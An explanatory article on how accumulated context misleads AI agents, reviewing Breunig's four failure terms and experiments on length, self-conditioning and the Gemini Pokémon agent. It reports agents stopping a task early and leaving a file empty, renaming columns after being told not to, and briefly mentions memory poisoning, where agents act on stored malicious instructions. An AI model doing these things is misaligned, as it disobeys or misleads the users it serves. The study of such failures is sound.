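# How accumulated context misleads AI agents: poisoning, distraction, confusion and clash

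## How an agent's context grows, and where the four terms came from

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Its context is everything the model receives in a single call, which for a simple chatbot may be little more than a question. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file or searching the web, a program carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. Companies use agents to write software, research questions and answer customers, and one job can take hundreds of steps. Each step adds text to the context, and each new choice depends on all the accumulated text, whether or not it is useful.

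In June 2025, the writer Drew Breunig named four ways accumulated context can mislead an agent in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents*: context poisoning, context distraction, context confusion and context clash. People who build agents adopted the terms almost immediately.

### The agent loop

Engineers call the program around the model the harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool definitions and the user's request. A tool definition describes what a callable function does and which arguments it takes. The model then generates either an answer for the user or a tool call. If it generates a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and runs the model again on the extended prompt. The old prompt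 is an exact prefix of the new one. Codex's requests to the model are stateless, so each one includes the full history.

Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a page in the documentation of the coding agent Claude Code, simulates a short session and gives each item's size in tokens, which are pieces of words. The figures are illustrative, but they show roughly how the items compare in size.

| Step | Tokens added | Context so far |
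|---|---|---|
| Start-up: system prompt, memory notes, project instructions, lists of tools and skills | 7,850 | 7,850 |
| The user asks for a fix to a login bug | 45 | 7,895 |
| The agent reads four files, and two sets of project rules load with them | 7,570 | 15,465 |
| The agent searches the code | 600 | 16,065 |
| The model explains the bug | 800 | 16,865 |
| The model makes two edits, and a formatter reports back | 1,220 | 18,085 |
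| The agent runs the tests | 1,200 | 19,285 |
| The model sums up its work | 400 | 19,685 |

The user typed 45 of these tokens. Files, search results and test output make up close to three quarters of what arrived after start-up. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher share in preliminary runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, where tool results accounted for about 84% of the tokens in an average turn.

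Tool definitions look small in the simulation because Claude Code now loads only the names of external tools at the start and fetches the full definitions when a task needs them. Loading every definition at the start uses far more tokens. According to Morph's *Claude Code Context Window*, a vendor's guide, a server with 20 tools then adds 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to every request, even if the agent never calls any of them.

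After another round of work, the simulated context reaches about 22,200 tokens, roughly a ninth of the example's 200,000-token context window (the largest context a model accepts). The user then compacts the session. Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary about 12% as long and reloads most of the start-up material, which brings the total down to around 9,100 tokens. Codex compacts automatically once the token count passes a threshold.

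Now suppose that on turn 3 the model misreads a file and writes that the bug is in a function where it isn't. Lindenbauer and colleagues give the loop a compact notation that shows where this sentence goes. Each turn Tᵢ consists of some reasoning, an action and an observation (the tool's output). The history before turn t is the sequence

(system prompt, user prompt, T₁, T₂, …, Tₜ₋₁),

and the model generates its next reasoning and action conditional on all of it. The mistake sits in T₃, so it is part of the input on turn 4, turn 5 and every turn after that. In a run of 50 turns the model reads it 47 times. By then it probably has company: actions that relied on it, the results of those actions, perhaps a plan that takes it for granted. Providers do cache the computation for the unchanged part of a prompt, which makes the rereading cheaper. The text still shapes the output.

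IBM's *Context poisoning*, a help page for the coding assistant Bob, warns that Bob re-sends bad data with every prompt until the user resets or compacts the session. Compacting may not remove the mistake, since whatever writes the summary may copy it. An agent can also carry the mistake into later sessions through the notes it saves.

Appending also leaves outdated information in the context alongside current information. When the working directory changes in the middle of a Codex conversation, the harness adds a message with the new directory and doesn't edit the earlier message, because that would invalidate the cache. The context then contains both directories, and the model has to infer from their order which one is current.

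A model can reread a mistake without acting on it. A capable model might notice the wrong claim on turn 4 and drop it, but only testing can determine how often models do so.

### Breunig's four definitions

Developers spent much of 2024 competing over the size of context windows, and by June 2025 both Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 accepted a million tokens. Many builders hoped they could put every document, tool and instruction into the prompt and let the model sort it out. In a post of 22 June 2025, usually cited as *How Long Contexts Fail*, Breunig argued that longer contexts do not produce better responses and that overloading a context can make an agent fail in surprising ways. He thought very large windows were good for summarizing and looking up facts, and advised caution with everything else.

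What set him off was a Google DeepMind report about an agent that played Pokémon. According to Breunig (2025), in *Context for Apps, Prompts for Chat*, his newsletter of that week, the report sent him into the research papers on long contexts. The four definitions came out of that reading:

- Context poisoning happens when "a hallucination or other error makes it into the context" and is then "repeatedly referenced". A hallucination is a false statement that the model has made up. In computer security, poisoning usually means that an attacker planted the bad data. Breunig's definition needs no attacker.
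- Context distraction sets in when the context "grows so long that the model over-focuses on the context" and ends up "neglecting what it learned during training". This is the only one of the four with length in its definition.
- Context confusion is the case of "superfluous content in the context" which the model uses "to generate a low-quality response". Breunig's main example was a prompt full of tools that the task didn't require.
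- Context clash arises when the agent accrues "new information and tools in your context" and the new material "conflicts with other information in the context".

Breunig presented clash as a worse form of confusion, and the distinction between them was unclear from the start. His example of clash is an experiment by researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce, in which models did badly when they were given a task in instalments. A few lines later, he attributes this result to "Context Confusion".

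On 26 June, Breunig's *How to Fix Your Context* restated the definitions and proposed six remedies, which keep material out of the context, shrink it or store it elsewhere. Superfluous "content" became superfluous "information", and a clash was now with other information in the "prompt", but neither change affects the meaning much.

### Two wider terms, and how the four spread

Two broader phrases were circulating in the same weeks, and writers often conflate them with Breunig's terms. "Context rot" is the older by four days. On 18 June 2025 a user of the forum Hacker News complained that models "poison their own context" and suggested the name for the way quality falls as a context fills up, especially with "distractions and dead ends". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted the comment on his blog and credited the user with coining the term. A glossary entry, EarlyTerms' *Context Rot*,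 instead credits a technical report of the same title by the company Chroma, but that report came out later, on 14 July. Context rot is a general loss of reliability as the input grows, whatever the cause, whereas Breunig's terms describe proposed causes.

"Context engineering" is the practice of deciding what goes into a context and what stays out. Willison (2025) expected the term to fare better than "prompt engineering", which most people took for a pompous way to describe typing into a chatbot. Breunig's posts appeared around the same time partly by luck. Willison, writing on Hacker News as simonw, called them "actually unrelated to that meme". Breunig (2025) soon adopted the phrase and defended it as the name of a new field in *Why “Context Engineering” Matters*, a talk he published on 24 July. He said his posts had "merely organized the ideas" that were already in research papers. He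 also reported that people immediately used the four terms to describe what they were experiencing. This is good evidence that the terms fit what builders thought they saw, though builders may have been wrong about the causes.

Most writers who repeated the terms added no evidence about the failures. *How to Fix Your Context* (Willison, 2025), a short post of 29 June about Breunig's article of the same title, repeats the definitions and calls the failures "four common patterns for context rot". Microsoft's *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, a lesson for beginners, illustrates each failure with an invented travel booking and doesn't mention Breunig. Splunk's *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Production*, a vendor's guide, describes the four as patterns that everyone who builds agents "will eventually encounter".

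The 100,000-token figure was stated with more certainty as it was repeated, although no new measurements supported the change. In the passage that Breunig quoted, the DeepMind report described the Pokémon agent as tending to repeat old actions as the context grew "significantly beyond 100k tokens", and called this "anecdotal". Four days after his first post, Breunig wrote above the same quotation that the team had found that anything beyond 100,000 tokens triggered the behavior. *Managing Your Context Is the Key to Successful Agents*, the O'Reilly article that combined his two posts, kept the quotation in its first half but gave the figure as fact in a later passage on summarization. By March 2026, the figure had become a "100,000-token threshold" in *Context Engineering* (Vishnyakova, 2026), an academic paper on agents in companies.

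Vishnyakova also credits Breunig with "context rot" as the umbrella term, though neither of his June posts contains the phrase. She discusses the Microsoft and Salesforce experiment under clash, but writes that the early wrong answers "poisoned the final reasoning". The same experiment has therefore been described as clash, confusion and poisoning.

The meanings also changed in teaching material. *Why short context fails*, a lesson on the course site DeepLearning.AI, leaves out distraction. It defines clash as information that is "too dissimilar" and confusion as information that is "too similar", such as two tools with nearly the same description. It also describes poisoning, clash and confusion as occurring in short contexts, well within the length a model can handle. The original post was about long contexts, but the change is arguably sensible, since a single false statement can mislead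 a model in a context of any size.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, came closest to testing the terms. Its teaching repository *Context Management with LangSmith Evaluations*, from around December 2025, contains demonstrations that anyone can run. The confusion test gives an agent about 75 tools, some of them near-duplicates. The poisoning test gives the agent a false goal at the start, such as collecting items that don't exist, and measures how often it refers to the goal and how long it takes to recover. The distraction test checks whether an agent still recalls facts from earlier in a long task. This is quite different from Breunig's definition, because an agent can forget a fact without relying too heavily on its history. The clash test is marked "Coming soon". The repository's introduction lists the measures but gives no scores.

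### Three grades of evidence

Claims are repeated so often that the number of places one appears is a poor guide to how well it is supported. How somebody found it out matters more, and three grades of evidence are worth distinguishing here.

The weakest evidence is an observation from a single run. A developer watches an agent fail, reads the log and finds a likely cause in the context. DeepMind's remark about the Pokémon agent is evidence of this kind. Such an observation can show that a failure happens but not what caused it, because nobody knows whether the agent would have done just as badly without the suspect text.

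Finding a correlation across runs takes more work, because somebody has to collect many runs and check whether failures are more common where some feature is present. For context confusion, Breunig cited the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of how well models use tools, on which every model scored worse with more than one tool to choose from. But the runs may differ in other ways too. If the questions that come with several tools are harder for some unrelated reason, scores will drop anyway. This problem is hard to avoid with agents, because hard tasks take more steps, and more steps make longer contexts. Failed runs will therefore tend to have long contexts even if length does no harm.

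The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that changes only the suspected cause and keeps the task, model and harness the same. Lindenbauer and colleagues came close to this design. They ran SWE-agent on the 500 programming tasks of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, once with its full history and once with every tool result more than ten turns old replaced by a placeholder. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of solved tasks was 32.8% with the full history and 35.6% with placeholders. When the same model could reason at some length before answering, the share fell from 40.4% to 36.4% with placeholders. Only the fall was statistically significant. Each comparison changed only how the context was handled, so that explains any difference beyond chance.

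Even so, the placeholder both removes particular content, some of it stale or wrong, and shortens the context. To learn which change matters, an experimenter needs a length-matched control, which means replacing the suspect passage with a harmless one of the same number of tokens and running the task again. If the agent recovers, the content was the problem, but if it does as badly as before, length is the more likely cause.

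## How much harm comes from length alone

Every failure that Breunig described also makes the context longer. An error is followed by work that relies on it, an agent's history grows at each step, and unneeded tools and contradictory messages take up tokens. So models may fail in all four categories simply because their input grows, whatever it contains. If so, a developer can delete any 20,000 tokens that the task doesn't need and expect roughly the same benefit. But if the content causes the failures, the developer has to find the bad passage, because a short context that still contains it will fail too.

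Studies had shown for some time that scores fall as inputs get longer, but few isolated the effect of length itself. Chroma's *Context Rot* report of July 2025, for instance, padded its inputs with ordinary prose, which can mislead a model as well as lengthen the prompt. Long inputs are also harder to search, and researchers often attribute the decline to retrieval, a model's ability to find the relevant passage in its context.

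### Essays, blanks and masked tokens

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, made retrieval as easy as they could. They split each short problem into the evidence needed to solve it and a question, then inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. The evidence stayed in one piece at the start, where earlier research suggests models retrieve information most easily.

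The problems came from four sets. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, here with worked steps included in the evidence. MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions, and HumanEval contains exercises in writing short Python functions. The fourth set, which the researchers built themselves, lists the values of 50 variables, and the task is to add three of them.

To check retrieval, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question word for word in a separate run, and counted any deviation as a failure. They ran this check only on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, because closed models sometimes refused to recite.

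The cleanest result came from Llama on MMLU, with essays by the investor Paul Graham as filler. Llama recited 97% of the problems exactly, both without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so Llama lost nearly two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

Some other results don't fit the description "perfect retrieval". At 30,000 tokens, Mistral's recitation rate on MMLU fell by 28.9 points, more than its accuracy did. Results from shorter inputs are often better evidence that length alone does harm. At 7,500 tokens, Mistral still recited 98% of the variable lists, yet its accuracy on the sums had dropped from 68% to 24%. Even there, the recitation check shows only that the model could find the evidence when asked to recite it. It may have looked up the wrong variable when asked for a sum.

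Essays can distract a model as well as lengthen its input, so Du and colleagues repeated the test with blank space instead. They also tried putting the blanks before the evidence, which keeps the evidence right next to the question. Finally, they masked the filler, which excludes it from attention, the computation a model uses to relate tokens to one another. The model then works with the same words as in the short version, but with a gap of 30,000 positions between the evidence and the question.

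The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, at 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Blanks | Blanks before the evidence | Masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sums | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −20.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −7.1 | −19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −19.4 | −21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −18.3 | −50.0 |
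| Mistral, sums | 68.0% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −17.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −7.9 | −15.1 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −10.1 | −11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −9.8 | −7.9 |

Blanks did less damage than essays in every row, so the essays' content made some difference. But blanks still caused losses of 7 to 48 points, even though they seem to contain nothing misleading. Keeping the evidence beside the question usually reduced the loss but never removed it, so some of the apparent effect of length comes from the distance between the evidence and the question.

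Masked tokens did more harm than blanks in five of the eight rows, which is odd if they are just a milder filler. A huge empty gap is itself a strange input, which may account for part of this. Du and colleagues link the decline to a bias about positions that models pick up during training.

Each result comes from a single run. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K with no filler varied between 64.2% and 70.6% across sets of runs, so a gap of a few points in the table means little.

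Three closed models held up much better, though the researchers tested them only with blanks. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval (five problems out of 164), one on MMLU and nothing on the sums. Gemini 2.0 also lost nothing on the sums and gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. The Claude results are hard to trust. Claude Sonnet's accuracy on MMLU fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%, well below chance, which looks more like a failure to follow the answer format than a failure of reasoning. Its printed scores for two tasks are also identical to the decimal, probably because of a copying error. At this input size, the evidence that length alone seriously harms a strong model is weak.

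Du and colleagues also tested whether shortening a long prompt restores accuracy. Mistral first recited the evidence from a GSM8K prompt padded with essays, then solved the problem in a fresh prompt that contained only the recited text and the question. With 26,250 tokens of padding, this raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The shorter prompt can't explain all of that gain, because reciting helped a little even without padding (70.6% to 76.2%) and the fresh prompt removes the essays' content along with their length.

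### When longer inputs also contain more answers

Breunig cited an older study of length as evidence for context distraction. In *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models*, Leng, Havens and colleagues at the data company Databricks (2024) tested 20 models on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, a search system picks passages that might answer a question and puts them into the prompt. The researchers varied the prompt's length from 2,000 to about 125,000 tokens and had GPT-4o grade the answers.

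Llama 3.1 405B reportedly got worse after 32,000 tokens, while OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept improving up to about 100,000. The detailed scores don't fully match that summary. Llama peaked at 62.3% with 16,000 tokens, slipped to 59.4% by 32,000 and ended at 42.6%. Claude peaked at 74.8% with 32,000 tokens, then fell slightly. GPT-4o climbed from 46.7% at 2,000 tokens to 76.9% at 64,000 and stayed near that level.

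Scores rose at first because a longer prompt was more likely to contain the answer. On questions about company finances, the search system's recall, the share of the relevant material it had found, was 9.7% at 2,000 tokens and 91.6% at 96,000. Each model's curve combines the gain from extra evidence with the loss from the other text added with it. The peak marks the point where adding more text helps and hurts equally, not the point where distraction begins.

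On Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, retrieval recall reached 100% by 8,000 tokens, so missing evidence can't explain failures beyond that point. The models failed there in different ways. Claude 3 Sonnet refused to answer on copyright grounds, the open model DBRX summarized the passages instead of answering, and Mixtral sometimes repeated the Chinese character for "dream". Only DBRX's failure looks much like over-focusing on the context. The added text was also all retrieved documents, whereas Breunig was writing about agents that repeat their own past actions.

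### The same task in a larger environment

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests agents directly by keeping an agent's instructions fixed while enlarging the environment it works in. In one task, the agent must collect final exam dates from a course website and from emails, then enter them in a spreadsheet. The large version of the task has more courses and emails than the small one.

The researchers measured each environment's size by fetching everything an agent would need to read and counting the tokens. They used 15 tasks at seven sizes, with five random variants of each. A script checked the final state of the environment to decide whether a run had succeeded. Each score below is the percentage of 75 runs that succeeded, so a single run changes the score by 1.3 points.

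| Environment, in tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 (medium) | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 | MiniMax M2.1 | GLM-4.7 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 96.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 | 78.7 | 69.3 | 76.0 | 74.7 |
| 16,000 | 84.0 | 70.7 | 57.3 | 80.0 | 62.7 | 69.3 | 56.0 |
| 32,000 | 84.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 61.3 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 38.7 |
| 64,000 | 65.3 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 25.3 |
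| 96,000 | 45.3 | 44.0 | 32.0 | 16.0 | 22.7 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| 128,000 | 34.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 | 10.7 | 20.0 | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| 256,000 | 14.7 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.7 |

Zeng and colleagues read the logs and found mistakes that were rare in the small environments. One agent had to list all the products in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200, found no match, stopped and left the file empty. Another changed the column names in a file after being told not to. A third correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. Stopping early seems to have been part of a wider pattern, since most models' tool calls leveled off in number once the environment reached 96,000 tokens, even though there was more to read.

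These declines are steep and come from realistic work. But Zeng and colleagues go too far in describing the design as isolating the effect of context length. A larger environment also contains more work, which can lower the success rate even if length has no effect. Suppose an agent copies each record correctly 99% of the time, however long its context is. It will get all 10 of 10 records right in about 90% of runs (0.99¹⁰), but all 100 of 100 right in only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰).

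Some models also exceeded their context windows. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 200,000-token window, but its runs in the 128,000-token environment came to about 433,000 tokens. When the window overflowed, the harness dropped the oldest text and the agent had to look things up again. At that point the agent's problem was missing context, which is nearly the opposite of having too much.

Attempts to fix the problem don't settle how much harm comes from length alone either. In the same environment, deleting half of the old tool calls and results whenever the context passed a set size gave GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek one more success each out of 75, and Gemini two more. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini the trigger was 200,000 tokens, well above the length of their typical runs, so the deletion may seldom have happened. Letting the model write a program that calls the tools and returns only the final result helped much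 more, raising GPT-5.2 from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek from 10.7% to 24.0%. Both models' runs also became shorter, but that may not explain the improvement, because such a program can also go through every page of a catalog without stopping early, which would help at any length.

### Long-context scores in 2026

The models in LOCA-bench date from late 2025, and newer ones are far better at finding things in long inputs. In the eight-needle version of MRCR v2, a common test, a long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens in March 2026. It also found that models with the same advertised context window differed widely in reliability.

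By September the test was nearly solved. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100.0% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8% in the same ranges. Willison thought that OpenAI "may have vanquished" a long-standing problem.

That is true of retrieval, at least, but Du and colleagues tried to hold retrieval constant. GraphWalks tests more than retrieval. The model receives a network as a long list of links and has to work out, for example, which points lie a given number of steps from a starting point. Agentpedia, a guide for developers, relays the scores from the June 2026 system card for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On this step-counting task, the model scored 91.1 out of 100 with 256,000 tokens and 79.4 with a million. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. On an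 easier task, finding the points that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 at a million tokens. So the best models of mid-2026 still did worse on long inputs when they had to reason over them, though these inputs were many times longer than those on which Llama and Mistral failed. GraphWalks has the same weakness as LOCA-bench, since a longer list of links usually means a bigger problem.

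### How a length-matched control works

Suppose a developer suspects that an agent does badly because its context is full of failed attempts. To test this, the developer runs the agent on a set of programming tasks under three conditions. The numbers here are invented.

| What the agent receives | Length in tokens | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 10,000 | 80% |
| The task and 20,000 tokens of neutral text | 30,000 | 70% |
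| The task and 20,000 tokens of failed attempts | 30,000 | 55% |

Without the middle row, the developer would see a loss of 25 points and might blame all of it on the failed attempts. The neutral text is the length-matched control, and it splits the loss in two:

80 − 55 = (80 − 70) + (70 − 55).

Length accounts for 10 points and the content of the failed attempts for 15. Whether the developer can trust this split depends on the number of runs. With 100 runs per condition, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points and just passes the usual significance test, while the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 6 and doesn't pass. With 400 runs per condition, both gaps would pass.

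The result also depends on the choice of neutral text. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, 30,000 tokens of blanks lowered Llama's score on the sums by 48 points, and the same amount of essay text lowered it by 85. A suspect passage of that length that lowered the score by 85 points would seem much more harmful than the blanks but no more harmful than the essays. The best replacement is usually the suspect text with only the suspect property changed, in the same place and at the same length. For a false statement about where a bug is, that means the same sentence with the right function name. For self-conditioning, where a model makes more errors because its context contains its earlier ones, it means the same history with the errors corrected.

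An experimenter can also hold the filler constant and blank out the evidence. Sainath did this in *When Long Contexts Break Logic*, using yes-or-no logic problems and three small open models. The control prompt kept the original format and length, so it showed how strongly a model favored "yes" or "no" when it had no evidence to reason from. Many apparent failures of logic came from this bias, and correcting for it raised accuracy to between 83% and 93% on several types of problem.

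Length is harder to control for in agents because their contexts keep growing after the experimenter changes a passage. An agent that reads a false statement may take more steps than one that reads a true one, and after ten turns the two contexts no longer match. The experimenter can avoid this by stopping the run at a chosen step, swapping the passage and scoring only the next action.

Testing for context distraction takes a larger experiment, because length is part of its definition. The experimenter has to compare the agent's own history with other text of equal length, at several lengths, say 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. If Breunig's account is right, the history should do more harm than the other text, and the gap should widen as the context grows. If the gap is as wide at 10,000 tokens as at 100,000, the history is harmful, but not because of its length.

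## Context poisoning: errors that stay in the record

Breunig's definition of context poisoning requires the agent to keep referring to an error, so a single hallucination isn't enough. Suppose a coding agent invents a file name, gets the reply "file not found" and moves on. The invented name is still in the context, but it does no further harm. It becomes poisoning if the agent keeps planning around the file, or writes in its notes that the file exists and looks for it again an hour later.

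Context poisoning means that an error in the context causes later trouble, so the agent would have done better without it there. A long list of errors doesn't establish this, because an agent that makes a mistake on one step in a hundred will make several in a run of several hundred steps, even if the mistakes are unrelated. This kind of poisoning involves no attacker, unlike the memory poisoning that *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studies, where an agent stores someone's malicious instructions and acts on them in later sessions.

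An error left in the context can do harm in two ways. The agent may continue to use the false statement, as when it keeps looking for the invented file. The error may also make new mistakes more likely, including mistakes about other things. Breunig's definition covers only continued use of the error, but the best-known experiment measures new mistakes.

### The Pokémon agent and the tea

The original example comes from Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report that prompted Breunig's posts. On 28 March 2025, Joel Zhang, a developer with no ties to Google, began streaming a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent playing the game Pokémon Blue. The agent finished the game after 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness as difficulties came up. A new run began in May with the finished harness and a newer version of the model, and took 406.5 hours.

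The harness read the state of the game from the console's memory and passed it to the model as text, along with a screenshot. It kept the agent's actions in the context and replaced them with a summary every 100 turns. Every 1,000 turns it also compressed the summaries. The agent maintained a primary, secondary and tertiary goal, plus several others such as contingency plans. Every 25 turns a separate instance of Gemini, called Guidance Gemini, read the same context, criticized the agent's play and tried to point out hallucinations.

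A false goal or a false line in a summary could therefore outlast the actions that led to it. The map of the game world was less prone to such errors because the harness filled it in from the game's memory.

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in the original. At several points the agent concluded that it needed the TEA, and it spent "many, many hours" searching for it or trying to give it to the guard.

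Google gives this story as an example of fixation and describes context poisoning as an especially bad form of it. Misinformation about the game spreads through the agent's goals and summary, and it can take a very long time to undo. The agent then pursues impossible or irrelevant goals. In one case, it reasoned that walking into a house and back out might make a guard move away from an entrance. Poisoning could also lead to what Google calls the "black-out" strategy. Instead of finding its way out of a place, the agent let all its Pokémon faint, which sent it back to the nearest Pokémon Center and cost it half its money. Google considers the failure closely related to the repetition it saw in contexts well beyond 100,000 tokens.

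The false belief about the tea came from training. The model had learned something true about one game and applied it to another, which is nearly the reverse of context distraction, where an agent neglects what it learned in training. This also makes it hard to tell how much harm the context did, because the model might have come up with the same idea the next time it met the guard even if somebody had deleted every mention of tea from the goals and summaries.

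The prompt for the May run told the model to act like a player completely new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. Google thinks this worked at least partly, since the agent avoided several hallucinations from other games, though the prompt may also have kept it from using some useful knowledge. But the model and the harness had changed too, so comparing the runs can't isolate the prompt's effect.

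Google says fixations were not uncommon and attributes them both to the agent's goal-setting and, more surprisingly, to the critic, Guidance Gemini. One likely reason is that the critic read the same context as the agent, including the false goals, and had little else to check them against.

Google gives no figure for how often poisoning occurred or how long it lasted. It also describes no test in which the agent replayed a stretch of the game with the false statements removed. The agent eventually won in both runs.

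### Errors that add up and errors that cause more errors

To show that earlier errors cause later ones, an experimenter has to know what a run would look like if they didn't. As with the copied records in the discussion of LOCA-bench, a constant accuracy of *p* per step gives a chance of *p*ᵗ of completing *t* steps without an error, provided the model never corrects a mistake. The chance falls to one half after about

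H = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

steps. The table shows how much depends on small differences in *p*.

| Accuracy per step | No error in 10 steps | No error in 50 steps | No error in 100 steps | Steps until the chance falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | less than 0.01% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 693 |

A model that is 99% accurate at each step will fail most 100-step tasks even without poisoning. Poisoning would lower its accuracy per step during the run, and only in runs whose context contains errors.

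Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked for such a fall with a task that takes almost no skill. In this paper, published in September 2025, the model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On every turn the user names one or more words, and the model has to add their values to a running total. With *K* words on turn *t*, the total is

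Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + D(kₜ,₁) + … + D(kₜ,K), starting from S₀ = 0,

where D is the dictionary and each *k* is a word. The main experiments used one word per turn. The user supplies the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge (their values), so any failure is a failure to carry out the steps.

Sinha and colleagues measure turn accuracy, the share of updates that are correct given the model's previous total. If the values are 40, −15 and 22, the correct totals are 40, 25 and 47. A model that writes 40, 27 and 49 gets only the second update wrong, because 49 is the right result of adding 22 to 27. Carrying a wrong total forward doesn't lower turn accuracy, so a decline means the model is making new mistakes.

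They tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and had them answer without any intermediate reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of runs would still have been free of errors. Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. The context was getting longer and also filling up with the model's own mistakes, and either could explain the drop.

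To separate the effect of errors from that of length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. This control for length is close to ideal, since a history of wrong totals is about as long as a history of right ones. With a fully correct history, the models did somewhat worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length did some harm. Accuracy on turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

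Larger models coped better with long contexts but not with errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct. When it contained errors, they got worse, much as the small models did. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from what makes language models useful. A model learns to produce the most likely continuation of its context, which lets it pick up a task from a few examples. If the examples are its own wrong answers, more wrong answers are a likely continuation, and a larger model is better at finding likely continuations.

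They also tried to stop the effect by letting the model see only its most recent turns. On Gemma3 12B, the shorter this sliding window was, the longer the model kept going successfully. The result fits self-conditioning, but it is weaker evidence than the artificial histories, because a short window removes length as well as errors. It also depends on the task, in which a model needs only the last total to continue. An agent that kept only its last few turns would forget what it had found out, and dropping old turns wouldn't have removed the Pokémon agent's false goals, which weren't in them.

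Telling the Gemma3 models to recheck their previous total before each answer helped early on, but the checks used so many tokens that the models ran out of context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

### Why the thinking models escaped

Thinking models write a long chain of reasoning before each answer. They learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not self-condition. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong.

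Writing out steps doesn't explain this by itself, because errors in the history still lowered accuracy when Sinha and colleagues prompted ordinary models to reason step by step. They offer two other explanations. Reinforcement learning may make a model less likely to continue whatever pattern it finds and more likely to work toward the right answer. The harness also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn more independently. In the reasoning they read, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

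That last observation may limit how far the result applies to agents. The dictionary and all the words so far are still in the user's messages, which contain no errors, so a model that ignores its old answers can in principle recompute the correct total. An agent can't always do that. If it misread a web page 200 steps ago and the harness has since replaced the page with a summary, the mistaken reading may be all that is left.

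Gemini 2.5 Pro is a thinking model too, and it still searched for the tea. So thinking may keep a bad record from causing careless new mistakes, but an agent may still act on a false statement in that record. Most leading agents now run on thinking models, so self-conditioning in the strict sense may affect them less than it affected the models in the experiment.

### Can a wrong sum stand in for a false belief?

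There is a good case for using sums, because wrong answers are indisputable and the experimenter can set the error rate exactly, neither of which is true of a realistic task. A wrong total is also like a false belief in that the model reads its own earlier output and relies on it.

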